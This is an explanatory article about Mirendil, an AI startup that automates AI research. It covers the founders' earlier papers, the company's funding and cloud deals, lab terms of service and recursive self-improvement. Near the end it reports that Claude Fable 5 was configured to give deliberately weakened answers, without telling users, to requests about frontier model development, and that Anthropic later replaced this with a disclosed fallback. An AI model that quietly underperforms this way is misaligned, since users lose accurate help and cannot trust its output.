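# Mirendil, the startup founded by former Anthropic researchers to automate AI research for science

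## What Mirendil is and how its aim has changed

Mirendil is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that builds software for doing AI research. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta started it after leaving Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in December 2025. Neyshabur is chief executive and Mehta is chief technology officer. Their two co-founders are Shayan Salehian, who came from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Tara Rezaei, an MIT graduate who had been a student researcher at OpenAI. The company had about 20 researchers and engineers when it launched on 24 June 2026, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). Directories give different founding years (2025 in Built In's *Mirendil*, 2026 in Simplify), probably because the founders left Anthropic close to the new year. The name comes from Tolkien and means "friend of precious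 things", according to *Mirendil* (Hamid, 2026), written for the investment firm Kleiner Perkins.

Mirendil (2026) wrote in its funding announcement of 12 November 2026 that it was building tools to put frontier AI research, meaning work on the most capable models, "within reach of every scientist and engineer". Its two products for this purpose are Lor and Fern. Lor is a platform on which hundreds of AI agents (models that work through many steps by themselves) write code and run experiments for days at a time. Fern is the company's own language model for coding and research.

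Mirendil did not yet appear to be selling these products in mid-November. Lor was free and open only to invited testers, and Fern was "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), which found no general release date for either. Rojas added on 22 November that the company had not disclosed any revenue. Investors had put in $1.2 billion over two announced rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

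### From biology and materials to AI research itself

News reports from March 2026 described a rather different company. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Neyshabur and Mehta were negotiating a $175 million investment, and it described their project as AI for fields like biology and materials science. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* repeated the report and noted that the terms were not final.

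The funding turned out to be $200 million, but the more important correction to the March picture is to the business. At the June launch Neyshabur described it as "AI for AI for science", which The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) explained with examples. A university biology lab might want a model that finds targets for new drugs but have no machine-learning team to build one. Mirendil's software would do the machine-learning work. Neyshabur also mentioned a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease. A company doing AI for biology, as in the March picture, would build that model itself, whereas Mirendil wants to supply the system that somebody else uses to build it.

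Mirendil's first users are also unlikely to be biologists. In *Investing in Mirendil*, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) explained why the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the June investment with Kleiner Perkins. They expected engineers and AI researchers to use the product first, followed by scientists and other less technical people. Their list of possible fields includes materials science and drug discovery alongside legal assistants and enterprise software. The company's job advertisements also suggest an early focus on AI work. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) described two, both about building AI models. One concerned new variants of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other concerned simulated environments for training.

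The founders' aim probably changed less between March and June than the headlines suggest. The undated Built In profile combines the two descriptions in one sentence, saying that the company aims to democratize AI research and development across the sciences, "particularly in biology and materials science". Mehta had also built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated research, so the idea was hardly new to him. Most likely, science was the purpose and automated AI research the means from early on, and the March story mentioned only the purpose.

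The emphasis has nonetheless shifted. The November announcement refers to science and technology in general without naming a particular science, and the models and tools that Mirendil has shown so far are for people who write AI code. 杨 (2026) reported in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that drugs, materials and robotics remain the long-term goal. The shift changes what would count as success. A biology company could be judged by its drug candidates, but Mirendil has to show first that agents can do useful AI research, and then that a scientist without AI training can use them to produce a good model.

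The company's public history fits in one table. *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* (Mowry, 2026), Google's announcement of the deal in the August entry, doesn't give a price. The figure comes from the news site TechCrunch, via Enterprise DNA (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Neyshabur and Mehta leave Anthropic |
| March 2026 | The Information reports talks over $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, for AI in biology and materials science |
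| 24 June 2026 | Mirendil launches and announces a $200 million seed round at a $1 billion valuation |
| 6 August 2026 | Google announces a cloud computing contract with Mirendil, worth more than $100 million over several years according to TechCrunch |
| 21 October 2026 | Mirendil presents Mirendil-Base, a coding model that one researcher trained with the help of AI agents |
| 26 October 2026 | Mirendil presents Fern, a further-trained version of Mirendil-Base |
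| By 12 November 2026 | Lor is in private beta, a test phase for invited users |
| 12 November 2026 | Mirendil announces a $1 billion Series A led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital |

### How a language model is made

Most of Mirendil's claims are about stages in the making of a language model, so it helps to know what happens in each.

The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. Engineers collect a very large body of text and code and cut it into tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Given a stretch of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1%, the training program adjusts the parameters so that the probability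 would be a little higher next time. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Although the training procedure doesn't explicitly teach facts or grammar, a model predicts "Paris" better if its parameters somehow encode that Paris is the capital of France, and it predicts the next line of a program better if they encode what the program is for. ZeroEntropy, an AI company, lists world knowledge, basic arithmetic and code completion among the things that models learn this way.

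Pretraining can be done cheaply at a small scale. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, described how he did it alone, in the evenings. His model has 3.8 billion parameters and went through 65 billion tokens in 43 hours on eight rented Nvidia chips, at a cost of $998. It scored 0.384 on CORE, a benchmark for models at this stage, against about 0.26 for OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The bill grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text, because every token passes through the parameters. A common rule of thumb is

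operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which for Vergnes's model gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Mirendil-Base is far larger. The company puts it between 100 and 500 billion parameters, or roughly 26 to 130 times the size of Vergnes's model, and says that the project used less than $10 million of computing. (The two bills do not cover the same things. Mirendil's includes preliminary experiments, data processing and the agents' own running costs, while Vergnes's $998 is for the training run.)

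Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the question "What is the boiling point of water on Mount Everest?", it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since a question on a web page is often part of a quiz. A base model for code is useful for finishing a half-written function but unreliable when asked to find out why a program is slow.

Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Engineers typically begin by training it on instructions paired with good answers. Then they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to the successful attempts. Code suits this method because a computer can check the result. If the task is to write a function that sorts dates, the training program runs each attempt on test cases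 and rewards those that pass. Mirendil made Fern by post-training Mirendil-Base.

Most organisations that want their own model start with somebody else's base model and do only the post-training, which is much cheaper than pretraining. Mirendil pretrained its own base model, and its larger claim is that a very small team can now do both stages.

### Agents and recursive self-improvement

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command until it finishes the task or gives up. Fern is meant for this kind of work. It can run commands and keep revising its code until the tests pass, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). In an AI lab, the task might be to fix a training run that crashed overnight. The agent opens the log, finds that the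 chips ran out of memory, restarts the run with smaller batches of data and checks an hour later that it is still going.

Automated AI research means using such agents to design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI. It covers much more than writing code. Bornstein and Aubakirova say the cycle includes proposing experiments, debugging failures, managing computing power and deciding what to try next, and they argue that a model must learn from training data that covers all of it. In a statement that Mowry published, Neyshabur made the case for the company by arguing that people can only get through this cycle so quickly, and that their pace has so far limited how fast AI improves.

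Recursive self-improvement goes a step further, because the improved model does the research that improves the next one. As Hamid put it, "Better models do better research. Better research produces better models." For example, a group of agents might try two hundred changes to a training recipe and find one that gives the same quality with 10% less compute. The lab could use the saved compute to train a stronger model and run the next agents on it, and they would find the next improvement sooner.

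Such a loop may speed up or peter out, a question that slogans of this kind tend to leave out. Each round makes the agents better at research but also uses up the improvements that were easiest to find. If the second effect is stronger, the loop continues but the gains shrink. Experiments also take time to run on chips, however clever the agent that designed them, so a lab with fixed computing power may soon be waiting for results instead of ideas.

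Mirendil's investors talk about the loop as the product, but the company was more careful in October. According to 杨, it said that a fully autonomous, self-iterating system had not produced Mirendil-Base and that a closed loop was still some way off. A human researcher chose the directions and judged the results. So far, then, Mirendil has described automated AI research under human supervision. It hopes this will lead to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, the founders' former employer, has described as a possible danger.

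### Seed rounds, valuations and neolabs

Startups raise money in rounds, and in each round investors buy newly issued shares. The seed round is normally the first large one, when the company has, according to Simplify, a prototype or a concept. A Series A comes next, typically once there is a product with some customers. The valuation is the negotiated price that the deal implies for the whole company, not the amount of cash it holds.

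Investors put $200 million into Mirendil's seed round at a valuation of $1 billion. That bought them 20% of the company if the valuation includes the new money, or about 17% if it doesn't, since the company would then have been worth $1.2 billion after the deal. News reports rarely make clear which they mean. In November The Wall Street Journal put the valuation at $5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, which would be five times the June figure.

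Both rounds came early by the usual standards. Mirendil had no product when it raised the seed money and had a free test version by the Series A. Raising money this early is common among what the trade press calls neolabs, which are new, heavily funded research companies usually founded by people from the large AI laboratories. The best known are Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, and Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The Next Web reported in June that Safe Superintelligence had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $32 billion and Thinking Machines Lab had raised $2 billion at $12 billion, and that both, like Mirendil, had launched on the strength of their founders. Investors in a neolab are paying mostly for its people and what they learned at their last employer.

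Some neolabs look for new ways of building AI, such as models that keep learning after their release, while others apply AI to a single field. Periodic Labs, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, applies it to materials science, and the March reports made Mirendil sound like that kind of company. According to The Next Web, Mirendil instead aims to build the research engine that a company like Periodic Labs would run on.

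## The founders' research before Mirendil (2017 to 2025)

The investors who funded Mirendil in June 2026 had no product to assess, so they pointed to the founders' earlier work. Part of that work is public, in papers that Neyshabur and Mehta wrote with colleagues at Google. The founders' work at Anthropic on automating AI research is closest to Mirendil's business, but it is much harder to check because outsiders know about it mostly from investors and the press.

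Neyshabur started out as a theorist. His 2017 PhD thesis at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago was about why neural networks work on examples they were not trained on. He then held research posts at New York University and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He joined Google in 2019, according to his homepage, *Behnam Neyshabur*. He has also published three papers in computational biology, the latest a 2018 method for predicting which proteins interact, so the biology in the March reports about Mirendil was not entirely new to him.

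Mehta, who was already at Google, emailed Neyshabur that year. He later recalled that Neyshabur already had something of a name in AI, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (2026). They published their first joint paper at a conference in 2021, on how a network's starting values can lead it to memorise its training data.

Neyshabur spent slightly less than seven years at Google and Anthropic combined, though Bornstein and Aubakirova credited him with more than seven years of work on "AI for science" there. He dates his goal of building an AI scientist to 2021, and most of his earlier papers are about how neural networks learn.

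### Sharpness-aware minimization

The best known of these earlier papers introduced a training method called sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM. It addresses the old problem that a large network can memorise its training examples, including wrong labels, and then do badly on new ones. Training lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples, but many parameter settings can reach the same low loss and still perform differently on new data.

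Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, with parameter settings as positions and the loss as height. Earlier studies had found that networks from wide, flat valleys tend to do better on new data than networks from narrow ones. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this into a training objective:

minimise over w: [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ] + λ‖w‖²

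Here w is the parameters, L is the training loss, and ε is a small shift in the parameters, of length at most ρ. The bracketed term is the highest training loss within distance ρ of w. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters.

Suppose that a model has a single parameter, w, and its loss has two valleys. The loss is 20(w − 1)² in a steep valley around w = 1, and 0.1 + 0.5(w − 4)² in a wide valley around w = 4. Ordinary training minimises the loss itself, so its best answer is w = 1, where the loss is 0. With ρ = 0.2, however, the worst loss within 0.2 of w = 1 is 20 × 0.2² = 0.8, while the worst loss within 0.2 of w = 4 is only 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12. Leaving the penalty aside, SAM's objective therefore favours the wide valley. That is sensible if new data shift the curve a little, because a shift of 0.2 raises the loss from 0 to 0.8 at w = 1 but only from 0.10 to 0.12 at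 w = 4.

Finding the worst neighbour exactly would take far too long in a network with millions of parameters. SAM approximates it with two gradients (the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness):

1. Compute the gradient at w and go a distance ρ uphill: ε̂ = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that higher point, go back to w, and take a normal downhill step with the second gradient: w ← w − η ∇L(w + ε̂), where η is the step size.

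The parameter starts at w = 1.1 in the steep valley, where the gradient is 40 × 0.1 = 4. The uphill move leads to 1.3, where the gradient is 12. With η = 0.01, SAM moves the parameter from 1.1 to 0.98, past the valley floor, whereas ordinary training would move it to 1.06. After repeated steps, the parameter hops back and forth between about 0.95 and 1.05. In the wide valley, it settles within about 0.001 of the floor. In a real network, where random batches of data add noise, the hopping presumably makes narrow valleys easier to leave.

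Foret and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the loss on new data is no higher than the worst training loss in the neighbourhood plus a term that grows with the size of the parameters. The practical method is based only loosely on this theorem. They left out part of the exact gradient to save time, and when they put it back in a first experiment, the results got worse.

Each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation it needs. The table gives the error rates of two networks of different depth on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

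| Network | Epochs | Error with SAM | Error without SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 22.5% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 18.5% | 20.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 18.4% | 20.9% |

An epoch of SAM takes about twice as much computing as a standard epoch, so a fair comparison is with a standard run twice as long. On that basis, SAM still clearly improved the larger network, which had 19.2% error after 100 epochs of SAM and 20.3% after 200 standard epochs. The smaller network did not benefit at first (22.5% against 22.3%) and did better only in longer runs. So SAM helped most where standard training had stopped improving or had begun to overfit, as it did with ResNet-152 between 200 and 400 epochs.

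The gains were larger when the training labels were unreliable. Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Ordinary training then reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures, and SAM reached 93.4%. They also found that SAM led to flatter valleys, with a largest curvature at the end of training of 1.0, compared with about 24 without it.

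SiliconANGLE called SAM a popular algorithm, and researchers still work on it. *SAMPa* (2024) presented a parallelised version, and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposed an implementation meant to follow the original idea more closely. But the 2020 experiments were all on images, and when Neyshabur and Mehta trained language models two years later, they used Adam, the usual method. SAM is good evidence that Neyshabur, one of its four authors, can help turn theory into a method that others adopt, but it has little direct bearing on whether agents can do research.

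### Minerva

Minerva is closer to Mirendil's present work because its makers turned a language model into a specialist in quantitative reasoning. It came from Blueshift, a Google team that Neyshabur co-led. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, Google's general language model at the time, and continued its training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They took care to keep the mathematical notation, which ordinary cleaning of web pages tends to remove or garble.

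Their main test was MATH, a set of 12,000 middle-school and high-school math problems. One problem is to find where the line parallel to y = 4x + 6 that passes through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. Minerva wrote out each solution step by step, without a calculator or other tools, and a program checked only the final answer, which is −10 in this example.

Much of the improvement came from majority voting. The researchers had the largest model generate 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most common final answer. For example, if 25 attempts end in −10 and the rest are scattered over 10, 30, −6 and other numbers, the method picks −10, so it can be right even when most attempts are wrong. This works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right.

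The largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on MATH. The best published result before it was 6.9%, and *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) still described the advance as roughly 7% to 50%. That comparison exaggerates what Minerva's training added, because the earlier result came from GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. Among the newer models that Lewkowycz and colleagues tested, OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before its extra training on mathematical data. That training raised PaLM's score to 33.6%, and voting added the remaining 17 points or so.

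A model might reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so the researchers read 100 solutions from the middle-sized model, which has 62 billion parameters. They estimated that about 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, and 30% at the hardest level. To check whether the model had seen the problems during training, they searched the training data for those it solved most confidently and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems, and accuracy did not clearly fall. Twenty is a small sample, but together the checks make plain memorisation unlikely.

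Minerva was weaker outside school mathematics. It solved 30.8% of 272 undergraduate problems the team took from MIT courses in subjects such as chemistry and special relativity. It also made many calculation errors, and it added two 18-digit numbers correctly only a little more than 20% of the time.

Minerva's scores are now of historical interest, since the leading models of 2026 easily solve problems like those in MATH and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Its method is still relevant. Training a general model further on a field's own texts took fourteen authors and Google's resources in 2022, and it is one of the things Mirendil wants a biologist or chemist to be able to do.

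The paper lists Neyshabur as one of four people who shared the leadership and advising. Mehta is not an author. Both then worked on Gemini, Google's next family of models. Hamid wrote that they helped to "drive" pretraining and reasoning in mathematics and code there. The Gemini papers on Neyshabur's list are credited to the whole team, so they confirm that he took part but not how much he contributed.

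### Language models for long inputs

Neyshabur and Mehta also worked together on models that can read very long texts. This is difficult because the computation needed for attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length. An input of 4,096 tokens has about 17 million pairs of tokens, while one 16 times as long, at 65,536 tokens, has about 4.3 billion, or 256 times as many.

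Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces*, tried an alternative to attention. (Mehta was first author and Neyshabur last.) A state-space model keeps a running summary of the text, called the state, and updates it at every token:

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ, yₖ = C xₖ

The input at step k is uₖ, the state is xₖ and the output is yₖ. A, B and C are parameters learned in training. In the simplest case, all of these are single numbers. If A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the inputs 8, 0, 4 produce the states 8, 4, 6, because each step halves the old state and adds the new input. A real layer has hundreds of such states, and those with A close to 1 fade slowly, so they can carry information over thousands of tokens.

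Computing one state after another is slow on chips built to do many operations at once. But the third output can also be computed directly as 4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 6, a weighted sum of the inputs. All outputs are such sums with the same weights, and a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, computes them together. The computation required grows roughly as L log L for an input of length L, so an input 16 times longer takes about 21 times as much computation instead of 256 times. When the finished model generates text, it can return to the step-by-step form, in which each new token takes the same amount of computation regardless of how long the text already is.

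Earlier state-space models were slow to train on Google's chips because the Fourier transforms were the bottleneck. Mehta and colleagues designed a layer that shrinks each token's representation from 1,024 numbers to 256 before running the state-space computation. The layer then expands the result and multiplies it by a second, wider version of the input. This multiplication, called a gate, lets the current token control how much of the remembered information passes on, which makes up for what the narrow computation loses. On long texts, their model trained at 5.3 steps per second, compared with 1.8 for the state-space model it built on.

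They measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They trained on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and tested on longer ones. The hybrid in the table replaces every fourth layer with ordinary attention over short stretches of text.

| Model and type of text | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
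| Gated model, books | 12.84 | 12.94 | 12.47 |
| Gated model, program code | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.12 |
| Larger hybrid, books | 10.52 | 10.44 | 10.10 |
| Larger hybrid, program code | 1.88 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Larger hybrid, mathematical papers | 2.51 | 18.27 | 125.2 |

The models in the first three rows predicted better with 65,000 tokens of input than with 4,000, the length used in training, which is impressive. In the last row, performance collapsed. Mehta and colleagues reported this openly and wrote that the ability to handle longer inputs tends to weaken as the model gets bigger or the data noisier, which is a problem for a method meant for large models. They also chose some settings taking the long-input results into account, an advantage the older state-space model didn't have.

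The results against the best competing models were mixed. The gated model did worse than a Block-Recurrent Transformer of equal size, a design that reads text in blocks and passes a summary from each block to the next. Neyshabur had also co-written the paper on that design. With no more training compute, the hybrid did better on books and code and worse on mathematical papers, but it had nearly twice as many parameters.

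The largest of these models had 373 million parameters, while Mirendil puts Mirendil-Base at 100 billion or more. The experiments show that two of Mirendil's founders had worked for years on getting models to use long inputs well. But results from models this small can't show that Mirendil's later model Fern makes good use of its context window of up to 10 million tokens, which is about 150 times the longest input in the table. Neyshabur's list also includes the 2024 paper on Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could take in millions of tokens, though he was again one member of a very large team.

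### At Anthropic

Neyshabur and Mehta moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left barely a year later, soon after the company released its Claude Opus 4.5 model, according to The Next Web. Neyshabur was a principal research scientist and co-led the Discovery team. Its goal, in his words, was to build "an AI Scientist/Engineer".

Anthropic's job advertisement for the team, *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, confirms that the aim is an AI scientist. It says the team was then improving models' ability to use computers, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. According to the advertisement, the team started there because computer use is good practice for tasks with many steps, and because models that can't do it get stuck in many kinds of scientific work. For instance, a model may have learned how to analyse a microscope image but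 still fail because the analysis program has only menus and buttons.

The advertisement shows what the team wanted to do but not how far it got. Hamid credited Neyshabur with co-leading "the computer-use work behind Claude". That fits the team's stated focus, but Hamid is an investor with an interest in the company's success, and there is no paper showing how much of the work Neyshabur did.

Mehta's work is more relevant to Mirendil but less well documented. According to Bornstein and Aubakirova, he began Anthropic's internal research platform alone and then saw what it took to spread its use through the company. Hamid wrote that he "initiated and led" the whole effort to automate AI research there, while SiliconANGLE said only that he helped launch it. None of these accounts describes what the platform could do in 2025, for example how many experiments it ran without help or whether its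 findings held up when people checked them.

The software presumably stayed at Anthropic, so the main thing Mehta could bring with him was experience. That may still be worth a lot. Someone who has run a system like this knows which parts fail first and which tasks researchers are willing to hand over, details that papers seldom include. Such experience was also scarce. In its March 2026 report on Mirendil, The Information noted that relatively few researchers had left Anthropic, whereas many had left OpenAI, Google and Meta to start companies. Outsiders, however, have to judge what the founders can build in this field by Mirendil's own platform, Lor.

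### Shayan Salehian and Tara Rezaei

The other two founders have much shorter public records. Salehian, an engineer, worked at Twitter before Elon Musk bought it and was later an early member of xAI. Hamid listed his work there as post-training, reasoning, the Grok models and agent infrastructure. If that is accurate, his infrastructure experience complements the published work of Neyshabur and Mehta, which is mostly about training models and hardly covers running large numbers of agents reliably.

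Rezaei was 23 when the company launched. The Decoder described her time at OpenAI as an internship. Both investment firms mentioned that she had won an Olympiad medal but didn't name the subject. Neither firm cited a publication or a finished system by her or by Salehian, so the investors were relying on references and their own impressions of the two.

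## The funding report, the launch and the cloud contract (March to August 2026)

The Information published the first news of Mirendil on 13 March 2026, citing people who had spoken to its founders. It reported that the founders were trying to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, and that Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins were in talks to lead the round together. It described Mirendil as the latest neolab to take on the expensive job of building specialised AI models, in this case for fields like biology and materials science.

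When Mirendil announced the round on 24 June, the amount had risen to $200 million and the valuation hadn't changed. So the founders sold a larger share of the company than the March terms implied, 20% instead of 17.5% if the valuation includes the new money.

Published accounts disagree about who led the round. Bornstein and Aubakirova wrote that Andreessen Horowitz was leading, and SiliconANGLE named no other leader. The Next Web reported that Kleiner Perkins co-led. But Hamid, writing for Kleiner Perkins, said only that the firm was backing the team "from day one", and investors who lead a round seldom leave that out. Most likely Andreessen Horowitz led and Kleiner Perkins was the other main investor. The chip maker Nvidia also joined the round. SiliconANGLE found Nvidia named in Mirendil's launch announcement, so it was a shareholder months before the Series A in November.

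The Next Web called this one of the largest seed rounds in the sector to date. Thinking Machines Lab had closed a round ten times as large eleven months earlier (Gülen, 2025, *Mira Murati’s AI startup lands massive $2B seed*).

| Company | Amount | Valuation | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil | $200 million | $1 billion | Seed round, June 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | $12 billion | Seed round, July 2025 |
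| Safe Superintelligence | $6 billion | $32 billion | All money raised by June 2026 |

The two seed rounds are otherwise similar. Andreessen Horowitz led both, Nvidia invested in both, and neither company had a product. Investors in Thinking Machines Lab got about 17% of the company, close to the 20% that Mirendil sold, but they valued it far more highly, perhaps because Murati was much better known than Mirendil's founders. The Safe Superintelligence figure is a total raised over time, so it doesn't show what investors will pay for a neolab at the start.

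### From building models to helping others build them

By June the description of the business had changed from building specialised models to helping customers build their own, which Neyshabur called "AI for AI for science". Hamid argued that a laboratory that wants to use AI for drug discovery or robotics currently has to become a frontier AI lab first, which only a handful of teams can afford. According to SiliconANGLE, Mirendil hoped to automate more than half a dozen of the tasks involved, including data preparation and debugging.

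Neyshabur's concern about access to AI research, which was part of the June pitch, is older than the March report, which didn't mention it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes posts in which he criticised his former employer two weeks before Mirendil's launch. He wrote that he had argued "for the last eight months" that AI companies were heading towards such limits, and that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science and is "net negative for humanity". Counting back from June 2026, he began arguing this around October 2025, when he still worked at Anthropic.

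### The investors' argument

Bornstein and Aubakirova gave the fullest version of the case for Mirendil. It goes roughly like this:

1. Training the largest models takes tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips. Money and talent have therefore collected in a few laboratories, whose lead is growing.
2. Those laboratories can't work on every problem that AI could help with, and much of the necessary data and expertise lies outside them.
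3. Outside experts need to run experiments and change models' parameters themselves, because writing prompts for somebody else's model isn't enough.
4. For that they need good open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a research platform like the ones that most large laboratories have built for internal use.
5. The laboratories have no strong economic reason to sell their platforms to competitors, and they restrict the use of their models for AI research.
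6. An independent company should therefore build the platform.

The main example for the third step is the coding tool Cursor. Its makers began with other companies' models, then built their own on top of open ones, and by June were pretraining models at SpaceX. Bornstein and Aubakirova wrote that the product performed better and made more economic sense after each change. But the last change happened inside SpaceX, which also owns xAI, one of the large laboratories. Cursor is therefore better evidence that outsiders can post-train a model than that they can pretrain one. Its makers were also software engineers, so the example doesn't show that the argument holds for chemists.

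The supply of open models is another weak point. Bornstein and Aubakirova acknowledged that Chinese models were filling the gap but doubted that they would do so in the long term. If open models became unavailable, Mirendil's customers would have to pretrain a model themselves or get one from Mirendil.

The laboratories use AI to build AI. Anthropic said in May that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web. But writing code is only part of research. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June, that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. The company also had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for any sustained period. In June the laboratories were keeping a very useful assistant to themselves, but they did not yet have the self-running research loop that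 Mirendil's investors were hoping for.

The fifth step matters most. The Next Web reported that Bornstein told The Wall Street Journal the laboratories were being "rational economic actors" when they denied customers the means to greatly improve their own models, and that "structurally, there has to be an independent company". How far the laboratories withhold those means depends on their contracts and on what their models refuse to do.

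### What the terms of service allow

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers may not use Claude to build a competing product or service, or to train competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also may not help anyone else do so.

Much depends on what "competing" means. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists models that customers may train on Claude's answers, such as tools that sort documents by topic, extract information or spot anomalies. It rules out general chatbots and models for open-ended text. The page is not entirely consistent. It begins by banning the development of any AI model without written permission, and it also prohibits using Claude's answers as "training targets". Yet the obvious way to train a permitted tool, such as one that detects angry customer reviews, is to have Claude label a few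 thousand reviews and use the labels as targets.

OpenAI similarly bars businesses from using its models' output to develop competing models, except in certain permitted cases. Its *Business terms* (2023) make an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data. Its *Europe Terms of Use* apply the same ban to consumers. These terms support Anthropic's statement to The Wall Street Journal that its own policy was standard among model providers. Anthropic added that the policy helps to keep frontier AI away from foreign adversaries.

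The contracts only partly support the investors' argument, because they obstruct rival developers but leave most scientific users free to train their own specialised models. A startup like Mirendil would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude to build a general coding model. But Anthropic's commercial terms seem to allow a hospital to use Claude to write the code for a model that predicts Alzheimer's risk from brain scans, because that model would not compete with Claude. Most of the scientists Mirendil wants as customers are in the hospital's position.

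### What Claude Fable 5 blocked

Bornstein and Aubakirova also pointed to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They wrote that the release "blocked advanced AI research" alongside dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra restrictions for general use. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, detect requests on certain topics and keep Fable 5 from answering them.

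In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). A fourth restriction appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said Anthropic had taken steps to "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, building the systems that spread training over many chips, and designing AI chips.

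Unlike the other three, this restriction was hidden. A programmer who asked for help with a pretraining pipeline could get a deliberately weakened answer and spend days looking for the fault in their own work. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers were still angry. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way.

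Anthropic quickly apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on 11 June. It kept the restriction but changed what happens when a request triggers it. In Anthropic's apps, the company's most recent Claude Opus model, which in June was the weaker Opus 4.8, now answers instead of Fable 5, and a notice tells the user about the switch. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

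According to the revised system card, Anthropic imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found the restriction legitimate even if commercial rivalry was part of the motive, but called the hidden version a serious mistake. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, thought the restriction made matters worse. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep moving and the imbalance of power would grow. His objection is strong if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, because the restriction doesn't slow Anthropic.

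However, "blocked advanced AI research" is too broad. According to the system card, the classifiers are narrowly targeted and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. By the time Bornstein and Aubakirova published their post, affected app users were also getting help from Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until two weeks before.

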